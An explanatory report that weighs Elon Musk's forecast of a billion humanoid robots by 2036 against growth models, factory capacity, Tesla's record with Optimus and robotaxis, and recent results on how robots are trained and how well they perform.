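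In the LessWrong discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, described another wartime pattern. He thought production of combat aircraft had grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If humanoid sales followed that pattern from 2026, total sales would reach between 280 million and 560 million robots by the end of 2036. A second year of tenfold growth would take the total well past a billion.

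With a more ordinary slowdown, the total would fall much further short of a billion. Suppose the growth factor for sales, about 3.4 in 2026, shrinks by 10 per cent every year. Sales would triple in 2027, double in 2031 and grow by less than a fifth in 2036, when they would reach 35 million. That would be a spectacular decade by the standards of most industries, but the total would be about 120 million robots, even if none wore out.

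### How quickly factories could expand

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In their scenario, this creates huge demand at the end of 2027, and companies have as much capital as they can use. They applied the wartime speed-ups to current growth and got 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, then lowered the estimate after looking at factories and parts. They considered 1.5 million to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 million to 10 million plausible, and thought more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

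The early part of the path to a billion is feasible if robots become good enough very soon, but the later part has no precedent. Makers would need to sell only 2.3 million robots in 2030, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. If makers sold 10 million that year, sales would then have to grow 1.9-fold a year, slightly less than doubling.

The faster sales grow, the more factory construction time matters. According to Denain and Rivière, a well-funded company could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. If sales grow 2.54-fold a year, a company must order capacity for 2.5 times its current sales if a factory takes one year to build, and for more than six times if it takes two.

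Long construction times do not put a hard limit on growth, because companies can build many factories at once. But investors have to pay for those factories before the customers exist. In 2034, makers would be selling 94 million robots, and investors would already have to be financing factories to make another 500 million a year.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At the same output per square foot, making 606 million a year would take about 1,200 such factories. Their total floor area would be over 600 square kilometres, most of the area of New York City. Better factory layouts could greatly reduce the space needed, and the supply of gears and other precision parts might limit production before factory space does.

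### Converting car factories

Todd makes the best case that production could grow much faster than usual. During the Second World War, carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years, and he suggests that high profits could lead them to switch to robots. The world's car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, at about 1,500 kilograms per car. If they made 80-kilogram robots instead, with half the output by weight, they could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

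At 840 million a year, factories would make a billion robots in about 14 months. Musk could therefore be right even if production stayed low into the early 2030s, provided that carmakers had finished converting their factories by about mid-2035. Denain and Rivière offer some support for this timing, reporting that Ford converted a large American plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, though the plant was still making vehicles afterwards.

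Measuring a factory's capacity by weight is the estimate's weak point. A press can stamp a heavy car panel in seconds, while a robot hand weighing about a kilogram contains many small motors and gears that someone has to assemble and test. Readers on LessWrong raised this objection, and Todd agreed that he should have allowed about a factor of two for it.

The correction may need to be much larger. Denain and Rivière estimated that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At those rates, a converted plant would make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, whereas Todd's method gives nine. Converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, so making a billion would take more than 12 years.

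Denain and Rivière's figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single plant, Agility Robotics' RoboFab. The plant makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000, and they assumed it would reach 60 per cent of that target. A mature factory might use its space much better. But even if factories could make three robots in place of each car, converting the whole car industry would give about 270 million robots a year, and people would have to stop buying new cars.

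Suppliers would have to change as well. A reader of Todd's essay argued that final assembly is rarely the bottleneck, because a large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers that can take up an entire region. A carmaker that converted its assembly line would still need suppliers to make hundreds of millions of robot joints. The reader also expected robots to take about 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production, which seems too pessimistic now that AgiBot has built 20,000 humanoids.

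Todd expected production to grow much more slowly if car factories were not converted to make robots. He calculated that if production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Sales have since grown to 55,000 a year, and the same calculation from there gives about 14 years, which is still longer than Musk's ten.

### Robots that build robots

Musk expects rapid growth mainly because robots will help to build robots, but factories can also hire people. Denain and Rivière estimated that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run factories making 10 million humanoids a year. At that ratio, the plants making 606 million would employ 2.4 million to 7.3 million people, a tiny share of the world's workforce. Robots would help more by working through the night and by working in construction, mining and parts production, which would take much more labor than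 the factories.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all of this work in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. He calculated that the whole system could produce a second copy of itself in about a year if it reinvested everything it made, or 20 months if it reinvested only half.

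A robot could pay for itself much sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the technical series behind Binder's article, gives the example of a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it earns back its cost in about six weeks. The economy takes longer to double because robots can't work without factories, machine tools and power stations, which have to double too. The result is similar to other estimates that assume full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

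Yearly doubling from today's starting point would still be too slow to meet Musk's prediction. But growth could be faster in the first years, because the existing economy can divert machinery and materials to robots while there are still few of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this shift in the United States. If factories run around the clock, the country has about 20 million robots four years after full automation becomes possible, and hundreds of millions after eight. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so if other countries expanded at the same pace, the world might pass a billion in about the eighth year.

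Under this model, the billionth robot would be built by September 2036 only if full automation became possible by about 2028. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to AGI, and that no one knew whether it would come in 2030 or 2050. If it came in 2030, the billionth robot would be built in about 2038 under this model.

Better technology could bring the date forward. The model assumes that industry keeps its present methods, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that better ones could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. If the initial build-up also went twice as fast, AGI in the early 2030s could still be soon enough for Musk's prediction to come true. Todd guessed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to raise annual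 production to a billion humanoids within about a year. Neither guess comes from a model of factories and suppliers.

The most serious objection to Binder's estimate came from a commenter on Part 1, who argued that chipmaking is so complicated, and its equipment takes so long to build, that even unlimited money might not double output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long waits by ordering more in advance. But he acknowledged that his tables might obscure the problem by including chipmaking in a larger industry. Part 2 also assumes a planner who always invests in whatever makes the economy grow fastest, whereas real companies compete, make mistakes and wait for customers.

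Even if Binder is right, many of the machines might not be humanoid. He expects an automated economy to use robot arms, self-driving excavators and manipulators on wheels. He based his calculations on humanoids partly because they are easy to compare with human workers. The world could therefore have a billion robots and all the output Musk predicts, but far fewer than a billion humanoids.

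## How do Musk's earlier forecasts compare with what Tesla has built?

Tesla has missed most of the dated targets Musk set for Optimus, and in early December 2026 it still did not say how many of the robots it was making. His worldwide forecasts have been more accurate so far, because Chinese companies were selling thousands of humanoids while Tesla was still redesigning its own.

### Forecasts for the whole world

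Musk rarely attached a date to his earlier forecasts. In 2023 he told Tesla's shareholders that people might want 10 billion to 20 billion humanoid robots. In May 2025 he spoke of tens of billions at an investment forum in Saudi Arabia, and in January 2026 he repeated in Davos that robots would outnumber people. He gave no year for any of these forecasts, so they can't be proved wrong by 2036.

In October 2024, Musk predicted at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040. Two years later, he said on Chinese television that there would be perhaps 10 billion by 2041. Tesla's schedule slipped by more than a year over the same period, so Musk evidently doesn't see delays at Tesla as a reason to expect far fewer robots in the long run.

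The number of humanoids worldwide gives Musk's 2024 forecast some support. About 3,000 existed at the end of 2024. To reach 10 billion by the end of 2040, that number would have to grow by a factor of about 2.56 every year, reaching roughly 16,000 by the end of September 2026. Makers had shipped about 57,000 by then, by Counterpoint's definition, so the industry is more than a year ahead of the pace the forecast required. But this early growth is the easiest part, and Tesla contributed almost nothing to it.

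### Targets for Optimus

Musk's oldest sales forecast for Optimus is one of his most accurate. When Tesla showed a working prototype in September 2022, he expected the robot to go on sale in three to five years, or between late 2025 and late 2027. He now expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, a few months past that range.

His later forecasts were much less accurate. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots that year, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Longport, an online broker's news service, described a plan for 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and reported that Musk had dropped the 2025 target, mainly because of problems with the hands. The top of Omdia's estimate for Tesla's 2025 shipments is a tenth of the 5,000 target. According to Electrek, Musk admitted in January 2026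 that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

Tesla will almost certainly miss Musk's forecast of 50,000 robots for 2026 too. That number is close to the likely total for all makers worldwide, and Tesla was not among the five largest in the first half of the year.

On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk gave dates for version 3 of Optimus, the first version meant for mass production. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that he planned to unveil it in February or March 2026 and to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026. In April 2026 he postponed the unveiling to "probably middle of this year", saying that competitors copy whatever Tesla shows.

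On the April call, he also stopped giving output targets. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and no factory had mass-produced any of them before. Musk said production would move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" and called the rate for 2026 impossible to predict. This was probably more realistic than his earlier targets, although it left investors with no target to check.

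| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Optimus on sale in three to five years | First outside deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
| 2023 | Demand for 10 billion to 20 billion robots | No date given |
| October 2024 | At least 10 billion robots by 2040 | Fewer than 100,000 shipped worldwide |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | Missed; Omdia's estimate is 150 to 500 |
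| During 2025 | 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | First target abandoned, second almost certain to be missed |
| May 2025 | Tens of billions of robots | No date given |
| October 2025 | Version 3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | Missed; Musk postponed it in April |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of the line installed by October |
| January 2026 | More robots than people | No date given |
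| April 2026 | Production in Fremont from late July or August | Tesla announced the start on 21 October |

Musk's forecasts about factories have been more accurate than his forecasts about robots. In early May 2026, Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, and replaced the production line with one for Optimus. Tesla told investors in its second-quarter report that it expected production there later in the year, and by 21 October the line had made its first robots. The conversion took less than six months, compared with the four months Musk had promised.

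The speed of the conversion supports Todd's argument that carmakers could switch to robots quickly if they wanted to. However, installing a line takes much less time than getting it to its designed output, and Tesla has not yet shown that it can reach that output with Optimus.

### Where Optimus stood at the end of 2026

Tesla published its third-quarter results on 21 October 2026. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Tesla reported that the Fremont line had produced its first production-quality humanoids. Tesla meant that its current manufacturing process could make a robot fit for sale, though it would keep changing both the design and the process. The company disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus, and it left the robot's entry in its factory capacity table blank.

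Musk was cautious on the call that followed. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla had installed most of the Fremont line. Musk said that reaching the designed rate of about 20,000 robots a week would take at least another year, possibly longer, because parts of the design were still changing. He expected Tesla to solve the remaining problems with the robot's AI, hands and durability around the end of 2027, and then to start delivering to other companies, beginning with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

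Tesla will need many of its early robots to practise tasks and collect training data. Lambert reported that the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 for this purpose. The first 10,000 robots, the number Musk had forecast for 2025, may therefore all be used for training, in 2027 or later.

He kept to the same schedule at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN report, quoted him as expecting "a very useful robot and one that is made at scale" in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) pointed out that he again gave no number. "At scale" could mean 1,000 robots a week or 20,000, so it will be hard to say whether he met this target.

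Accounts of the meeting differ on when households will get Optimus. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that Musk thought the robot could reach homes in about a year. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary, reported that industrial customers would come first and homes later, as output grew. The second account is more plausible, because Tesla had neither announced a price nor started taking orders.

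Musk also told the meeting that, as a rough estimate, Optimus might eventually bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue and its Cybercab robotaxi about 15 per cent. Tesla's revenue in the third quarter was $28 billion, or about $112 billion a year, almost none of it from either product. If its other businesses stayed that size and made up the remaining 5 per cent, Optimus would bring in about $1.8 trillion a year. If each robot sold for $30,000, about the price of a Cybercab, Tesla would have to sell about 60 million a year.

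Tesla's spending at least suggests that it takes the plan seriously. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla's quarterly research spending rose 69 per cent from a year earlier to $2.76 billion, while capital spending more than doubled to $4.7 billion. Net profit fell by 43 per cent. Much of the money goes to AI, chips and cars, so Optimus accounts for only part of it.

### Planned capacity

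Tesla hopes the Fremont line will eventually make 1 million robots a year. On a July 2026 call, it gave a target of 10 million a year for a second factory, in Austin, Texas, which will make version 4, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla has begun building the Austin factory, and in April Musk expected production there to start around the summer of 2027. Both figures assume the factories are running at full speed.

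At full output, Fremont would make 1 million robots a year and the two factories together 11 million, so they would need 91 years to make a billion. Even if both reached full output by the start of 2030, they would have made only about 73 million robots by September 2036, or 7 per cent of Musk's forecast. To supply the 606 million robots that the world would have to buy in 2036, the industry would need 55 times Tesla's planned capacity.

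Over the next few years, though, Tesla plans to build more robots than Musk's forecast requires. On a path of steady growth to a billion, the world would need to make about 900,000 robots in 2029 and 5.8 million in 2031. Fremont alone could make the 900,000 if it reached full output by the start of 2029, and Texas could make more than the 5.8 million if it reached full output by 2031. Tesla could therefore be a year or two late with both factories and the forecast would still be possible, provided that customers wanted the robots.

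According to a call transcript published by AllMind, Musk said Optimus would be harder to scale than any product Tesla had made, because everything in it is new. Electric cars have wheels, mirrors and windscreens like other cars, so Tesla could buy those parts from existing suppliers.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Musk has been forecasting driverless cars for longer than humanoid robots. The two problems are similar because both require a neural network to control a heavy machine around people. Tesla missed two of his deadlines for driverless cars. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

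Tesla started a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. On the October 2025 call, the company expected to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of that year, including places in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, according to Tesla North. The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported that by December 2026 the service covered eight cities, all in Texas and Florida. Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places. Tesla therefore reached the low end of its forecast about a year late and had still not reached Nevada or Arizona.

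But the service now runs without a supervisor in the car, and it is growing fast. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the cars had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and 1 million by 3 September. The total was about 2 million by the end of September, and Tesla announced 10 million on 2 December (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

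Kothari noted that Tesla did not explain whether the 10 million included miles with a human supervisor. The earlier totals suggest that the figure may exclude them. Those totals grew by a little under 20 per cent a week, and nine more weeks at that pace would take 2 million miles to about 10 million. Such growth cannot last long, because a year of it would multiply the total by more than 10,000, which is roughly how much the number of humanoids would have to multiply over ten years to meet Musk's forecast.

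Tesla's robotaxi fleet is still small beside the million cars that Musk predicted for 2020. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla registered 285 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on a single day in late November, and that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 on the road. Tesla also uses some Model Y cars as robotaxis, but the total is probably less than 1 per cent of Musk's figure.

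In 2019 Musk was counting on a software update to turn customers' cars into robotaxis. Tesla has now delivered more than 10 million cars, and 1.74 million customers subscribed to its driver-assistance software in the third quarter of 2026, but they must still watch the road. Musk now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported that at the December meeting he was "99 per cent" confident that the software would be able to drive unsupervised anywhere in the world that year, although governments might not allow it.

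His forecasts of government approval have slipped too. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve the supervised version in February. In December he was hoping that China and the whole European Union would approve it by the end of the month. Regulators in several European countries had approved it by then.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, launched driverless taxis before Tesla and has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October 2026, but that Waymo still drove seven times as many across the country. Musk's forecast of a billion robots is for the whole world, so other companies' robots count towards it. Someone who predicted in 2016 that any company would launch driverless taxis would have waited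 much less time than someone who trusted Tesla's dates. AgiBot and Unitree are similarly ahead of Tesla in humanoids.

Robots might take longer to develop than driverless cars because a general-purpose robot has to do thousands of different tasks, while a car only has to drive. Tesla also has no fleet of robots to collect data from, as it did with millions of customers' cars. But a robot's mistakes are often less serious. A factory can keep a robot behind a fence and still find it useful if it drops a few boxes, whereas a robotaxi has to be very safe before it can carry anyone without supervision. Companies may therefore be able to use imperfect robots much earlier than imperfect driverless cars.

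Musk's million robotaxis are already six years late. If his billion humanoid robots are also six years late, the world would reach that number in 2042, and the number of robots would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 each year. If reaching a billion takes twice as long as he predicted, the date would be 2046 and the growth factor 1.6. That would be close to Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2050. Both calculations assume there will be enough demand for a billion robots.

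### His forecasts for car production

Musk's record on car production is more encouraging, at least up to 2020. In 2014, when Tesla was selling about 32,000 cars a year, he planned for it to make 500,000 a year by 2020. It delivered 499,550 in 2020. But in 2016 he had brought the target forward to 2018, when Tesla delivered only about 245,000. As with Optimus, his original forecast was more accurate than the more ambitious one he made later.

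Musk wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, and it reached that rate six months late, at the end of June 2018. That is a reason to take the target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week seriously, even if Tesla reaches it late. The comparison is limited, though, because Tesla already knew how to make cars that worked.

Tesla is far from meeting the earlier forecast most similar to Musk's robot prediction. In 2020 he said that Tesla would probably make 20 million vehicles a year before 2030. It delivered 486,532 in the third quarter of 2026, 2 per cent fewer than a year earlier. That is a rate of about 1.9 million a year, and Tesla would have to increase it tenfold in less than four years to meet the forecast.

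Even the forecast that came true required much slower growth than a billion robots would. Tesla's car sales grew about 60 per cent a year between 2014 and 2020. At that rate, humanoid sales would rise from 55,000 in 2026 to about 6 million in 2036, about 1 per cent of the global sales needed that year to reach a billion robots.

### Have most forecasters been too cautious?

The record of recent AI forecasts is evidence in Musk's favor. Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but they were more accurate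 than most of the people who might have dismissed their forecasts as sales talk.

Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. The models had reached 94 per cent by September.

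These results apply to part of the robot problem. A humanoid needs AI that can understand its surroundings and plan what to do, and people who doubted such AI would come soon have mostly been wrong. If it improves as quickly as AI for mathematics, software may stop being the main obstacle within a few years.

They apply much less to making the robots. An AI company can offer a new model to millions of people the day it is ready, and can test many versions at once. A robot maker that changes the design of a finger may need new tools and parts, and must then wait to see how long the finger lasts. Musk's record is consistent with this difference. The AI leaders in Todd's study were slightly too optimistic, while Musk's forecast for Optimus production in 2025 was too high by a factor of at least ten.

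But forecasters have also underestimated humanoid hardware, as TrendForce did for 2026. One such mistake would make little difference, but the same mistake repeated every year would compound. For the world to reach a billion robots by 2036, the annual growth factor for sales would have to be only about 30 per cent higher than the one IDC expects until 2030, but it would have to stay that high until 2036.

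Todd's study makes it harder to dismiss Musk's forecast just because it sounds extreme, but it is much weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of robots will be built on time.

### The million robots in Musk's pay award

Musk also has a personal reason to promote Optimus. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give him about 424 million shares over ten years, in 12 equal parts. To earn each part, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet a business goal. One of those goals is to deliver a million robots. Tesla valued his pay for 2025 at about $158 billion, according to 每经网.

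The first part of the award requires a market value of $2 trillion, and Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion on the day of the December meeting. Forecasts of a huge robot market can help raise the share price, so Musk may benefit from his prediction of a billion robots long before 2036. But forecasts cannot meet the award's delivery goal, which gives him a strong reason to build the robots, and perhaps to deliver them before they are reliable.

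The goal of a million robots in ten years in Musk's pay award is modest compared with what he says in public. Fremont could make that many in one year at its designed rate, and they would be only 0.1 per cent of the billion he expects the world to have. The goal for cars is similarly modest, at 20 million over Tesla's whole history, whereas in 2020 he predicted 20 million a year. Boards don't usually set pay goals at the level they think most likely, so the million is a poor guide to what Tesla's directors expect. But Musk can earn the part of his award tied to robots even if his forecast for the world is a hundred times too high.

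## How do humanoid robots learn to work, and how well do they do it?

Humanoid robots now learn most tasks by imitating people. In 2026 AI-controlled robots succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time at a few repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses. But humanoids from the American company Figure finished only a little over half of their chores in homes that were new to them. A billion robots could not all work on production lines, so Musk's forecast depends heavily on how quickly they get better at unfamiliar work.

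### From demonstrations to a trained robot

Training usually starts with recordings of people. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, often by moving a pair of mechanical arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. A cheaper method is to have people wear cameras while they do a job by hand. These recordings contain no robot movements, so the software has to learn how a machine with different arms and fingers could get the same result.

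Engineers use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most engineers start from an existing model that connects images with words. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. About 4 billion of them come from a model that Google had trained, and a separate network of 860 million parameters generates the movements.

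The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It outputs the next 50 movements, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model produces another 50 from new images.

Training adjusts the parameters so that the model's movements match those in the recordings. In simplified form, it maximises the average of this quantity:

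log π(a | o, c)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movements a, given the camera and joint-sensor readings o and the instruction and other context c. A higher average means the model imitates the recorded movements more closely.

Imitation works badly when demonstrators do a task differently. If half of them fold a shirt from the left and half from the right, a model may average the two and do neither properly. Ai and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This let them train on failures as well as successes, then request top quality and no mistakes when the robot was working. To test the labels, they trained eight models, some with labels and some without, on different amounts of laundry data, from the best 30 per cent to all of it. The robot kept improving as they added worse recordings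 with labels, but the extra data could make it worse when the labels were left out.

Companies teach walking and balance differently, with reinforcement learning. A program tries out movements, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts itself to score higher. Doing this from scratch on real robots would break many of them, so engineers use simulations. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that learned from about 1,000 hours of human motion and practised in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even at real-time speed, one hour of such training would provide about 23 years of experience. Figure also varied the simulated conditions at random to prepare the controller for differences between the simulations and the real world.

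Robots can practise on real tasks too, once they are good enough not to damage much. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a model that used reinforcement learning on real robots, and the company said it could double the robots' output on jobs such as making espresso (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025). The newer π0.7 model learned partly from recordings of those robots. It matched them on espresso, laundry and box building with no further practice, and was faster at the hardest laundry task and at building boxes.

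A person can also talk π0.7 through a new job. Its robot data included no examples of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job that takes up to five minutes, and asking for the whole job at once did not work. It did much better when a person gave one instruction at a time. The researchers then trained a planner on those instructions, and with it the robot could do about as well without the person.

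### Why training data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. No similar archive exists for physical work. The internet has an enormous amount of video, but a video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard they turned the wrench or what their fingers felt.

Robots can record their own movements and forces, but only in real time. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, trained its factory robots' AI on 100,000 hours of real-world robot data (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). A single robot running day and night would need more than 11 years to record that much.

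Figure pays people to film themselves instead. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported that contributors had uploaded 16 million videos of chores and other work and earned $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. They were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would match the hours in Xiaomi's entire dataset in less than two and a half days. An hour of human video is probably much less useful than an hour of robot data, but human video is far more varied. Every 1,000 hours of Figure's videos covers 373 tasks and 1,146 objects. The company planned to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the next 12 months.

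Simulation can fill part of the gap. In March 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced robotics models and simulation software for training and testing robots before deployment (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Simulation has helped more with walking than with handling objects, because a foot on a hard floor is much easier to model than a wet dishcloth.

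A model that has already trained on many robots needs much less data to control a new one. Parada (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's smallest robot model could usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. But with more hours of data for each task, the success rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on one such robot and from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on another (Google DeepMind, 2026).

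### The Optimus Academy

Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what Musk calls the Optimus Academy. He compared the robots to toddlers, who start out wobbly and learn by playing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said the robots would first learn by watching people and then improve through "self-play", meaning practice on their own. Business Insider reported in October 2026 that trainers in Fremont were wearing helmets with cameras to record tasks for Optimus.

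The Academy could quickly produce more robot data than existing collections hold. If 10,000 robots each practised for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily, as much as Xiaomi used in total. The recordings would include the robots' own movements, mistakes and recoveries, which human video lacks. Much of the practice would be clumsy, but the laundry experiment by Ai and colleagues suggests that clumsy attempts are useful if they are labelled for quality.

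Producing those labels could be difficult. A computer can practise chess against itself because the rules determine who won. A robot practising laundry needs some way to judge whether the shirt is folded well, and someone has to crumple it again for the next attempt. Unless Tesla can automate both steps, it will need a lot of people to run the Academy. Tesla will also need robot hands that survive months of practice.

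The plan is not especially expensive for this industry. At $24,000 each, roughly the average revenue per humanoid in 2025, 20,000 robots would cost $480 million, though each of Tesla's early robots probably costs more than that to make. The Fremont line is designed to make 20,000 robots in a week. But Tesla has to build thousands of robots before it can learn how well this training works, and Chinese companies already have robots collecting data.

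### Tests in unfamiliar places

In September 2026, Figure published results from the year's most informative test of a humanoid. Robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had trained for these chores elsewhere but had never encountered these rooms or the toys, towels and bedding in the test.

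According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure gave its robots no credit for partly finished jobs and counted a single safety intervention by a person as a failure. To pass the living-room test, for example, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same chores, but without Figure's collection of human videos, succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

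That comparison probably overstates how much Figure's videos help. According to 腾讯科技, the weaker version started from random numbers, whereas most robot models, including Figure's previous one, start from an existing vision-language model. So the test compared training on the videos with no earlier training. Better evidence is that Helix 2.5, with half as much data on the specific chores, did as well in 30 new homes as the previous model had in a single place where it had trained.

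Figure also reported that success rose predictably as it added human video, much as language models improve with more text. If this continues, Figure can make its robots more reliable by collecting more video. But 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the field thought the robot did not really generalise. Three chores are too few to settle the question.

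The robot was also slow at some tasks. In Figure's videos, it tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Most people could fold them in about a minute.

Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.7 model could transfer a skill from one robot to another. The company had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on the much heavier industrial arms used in the test. The model folded a shirt with the heavy arms in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. The model therefore did about as well as experts controlling the arms remotely, which is a much lower standard than folding a shirt by hand. The experts failed about one time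 in five, so the arms and their controls were probably part of the problem.

Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They acknowledged that they had so much training data that they could not be sure which tasks were really new. None of their robots walked, and all had simple two-fingered grippers.

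Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a walking humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reported that the robot picked things up from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time, from a table 68.4 per cent and from the floor 45.7 per cent. Its results with a five-fingered hand varied even more: it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a product page for a newer version, advertises "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

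Robot companies produced all of these results themselves. An independent benchmark, *WorldLeague* (2026), tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks. A system succeeded only if it reached the whole goal without breaking any of the task's rules. The best system, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 13 of the 60. AI models' rapid progress in mathematics has not carried over fully to physical tasks.

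| System and task | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | 30 unfamiliar homes, 420 trials | 56% |
| Same chores without the human videos | Same homes | 9% |
| π0.7, folding a shirt | Arms that had no laundry data | 80% |
| Expert teleoperators, folding a shirt | Same arms, first attempts | 80.6% |
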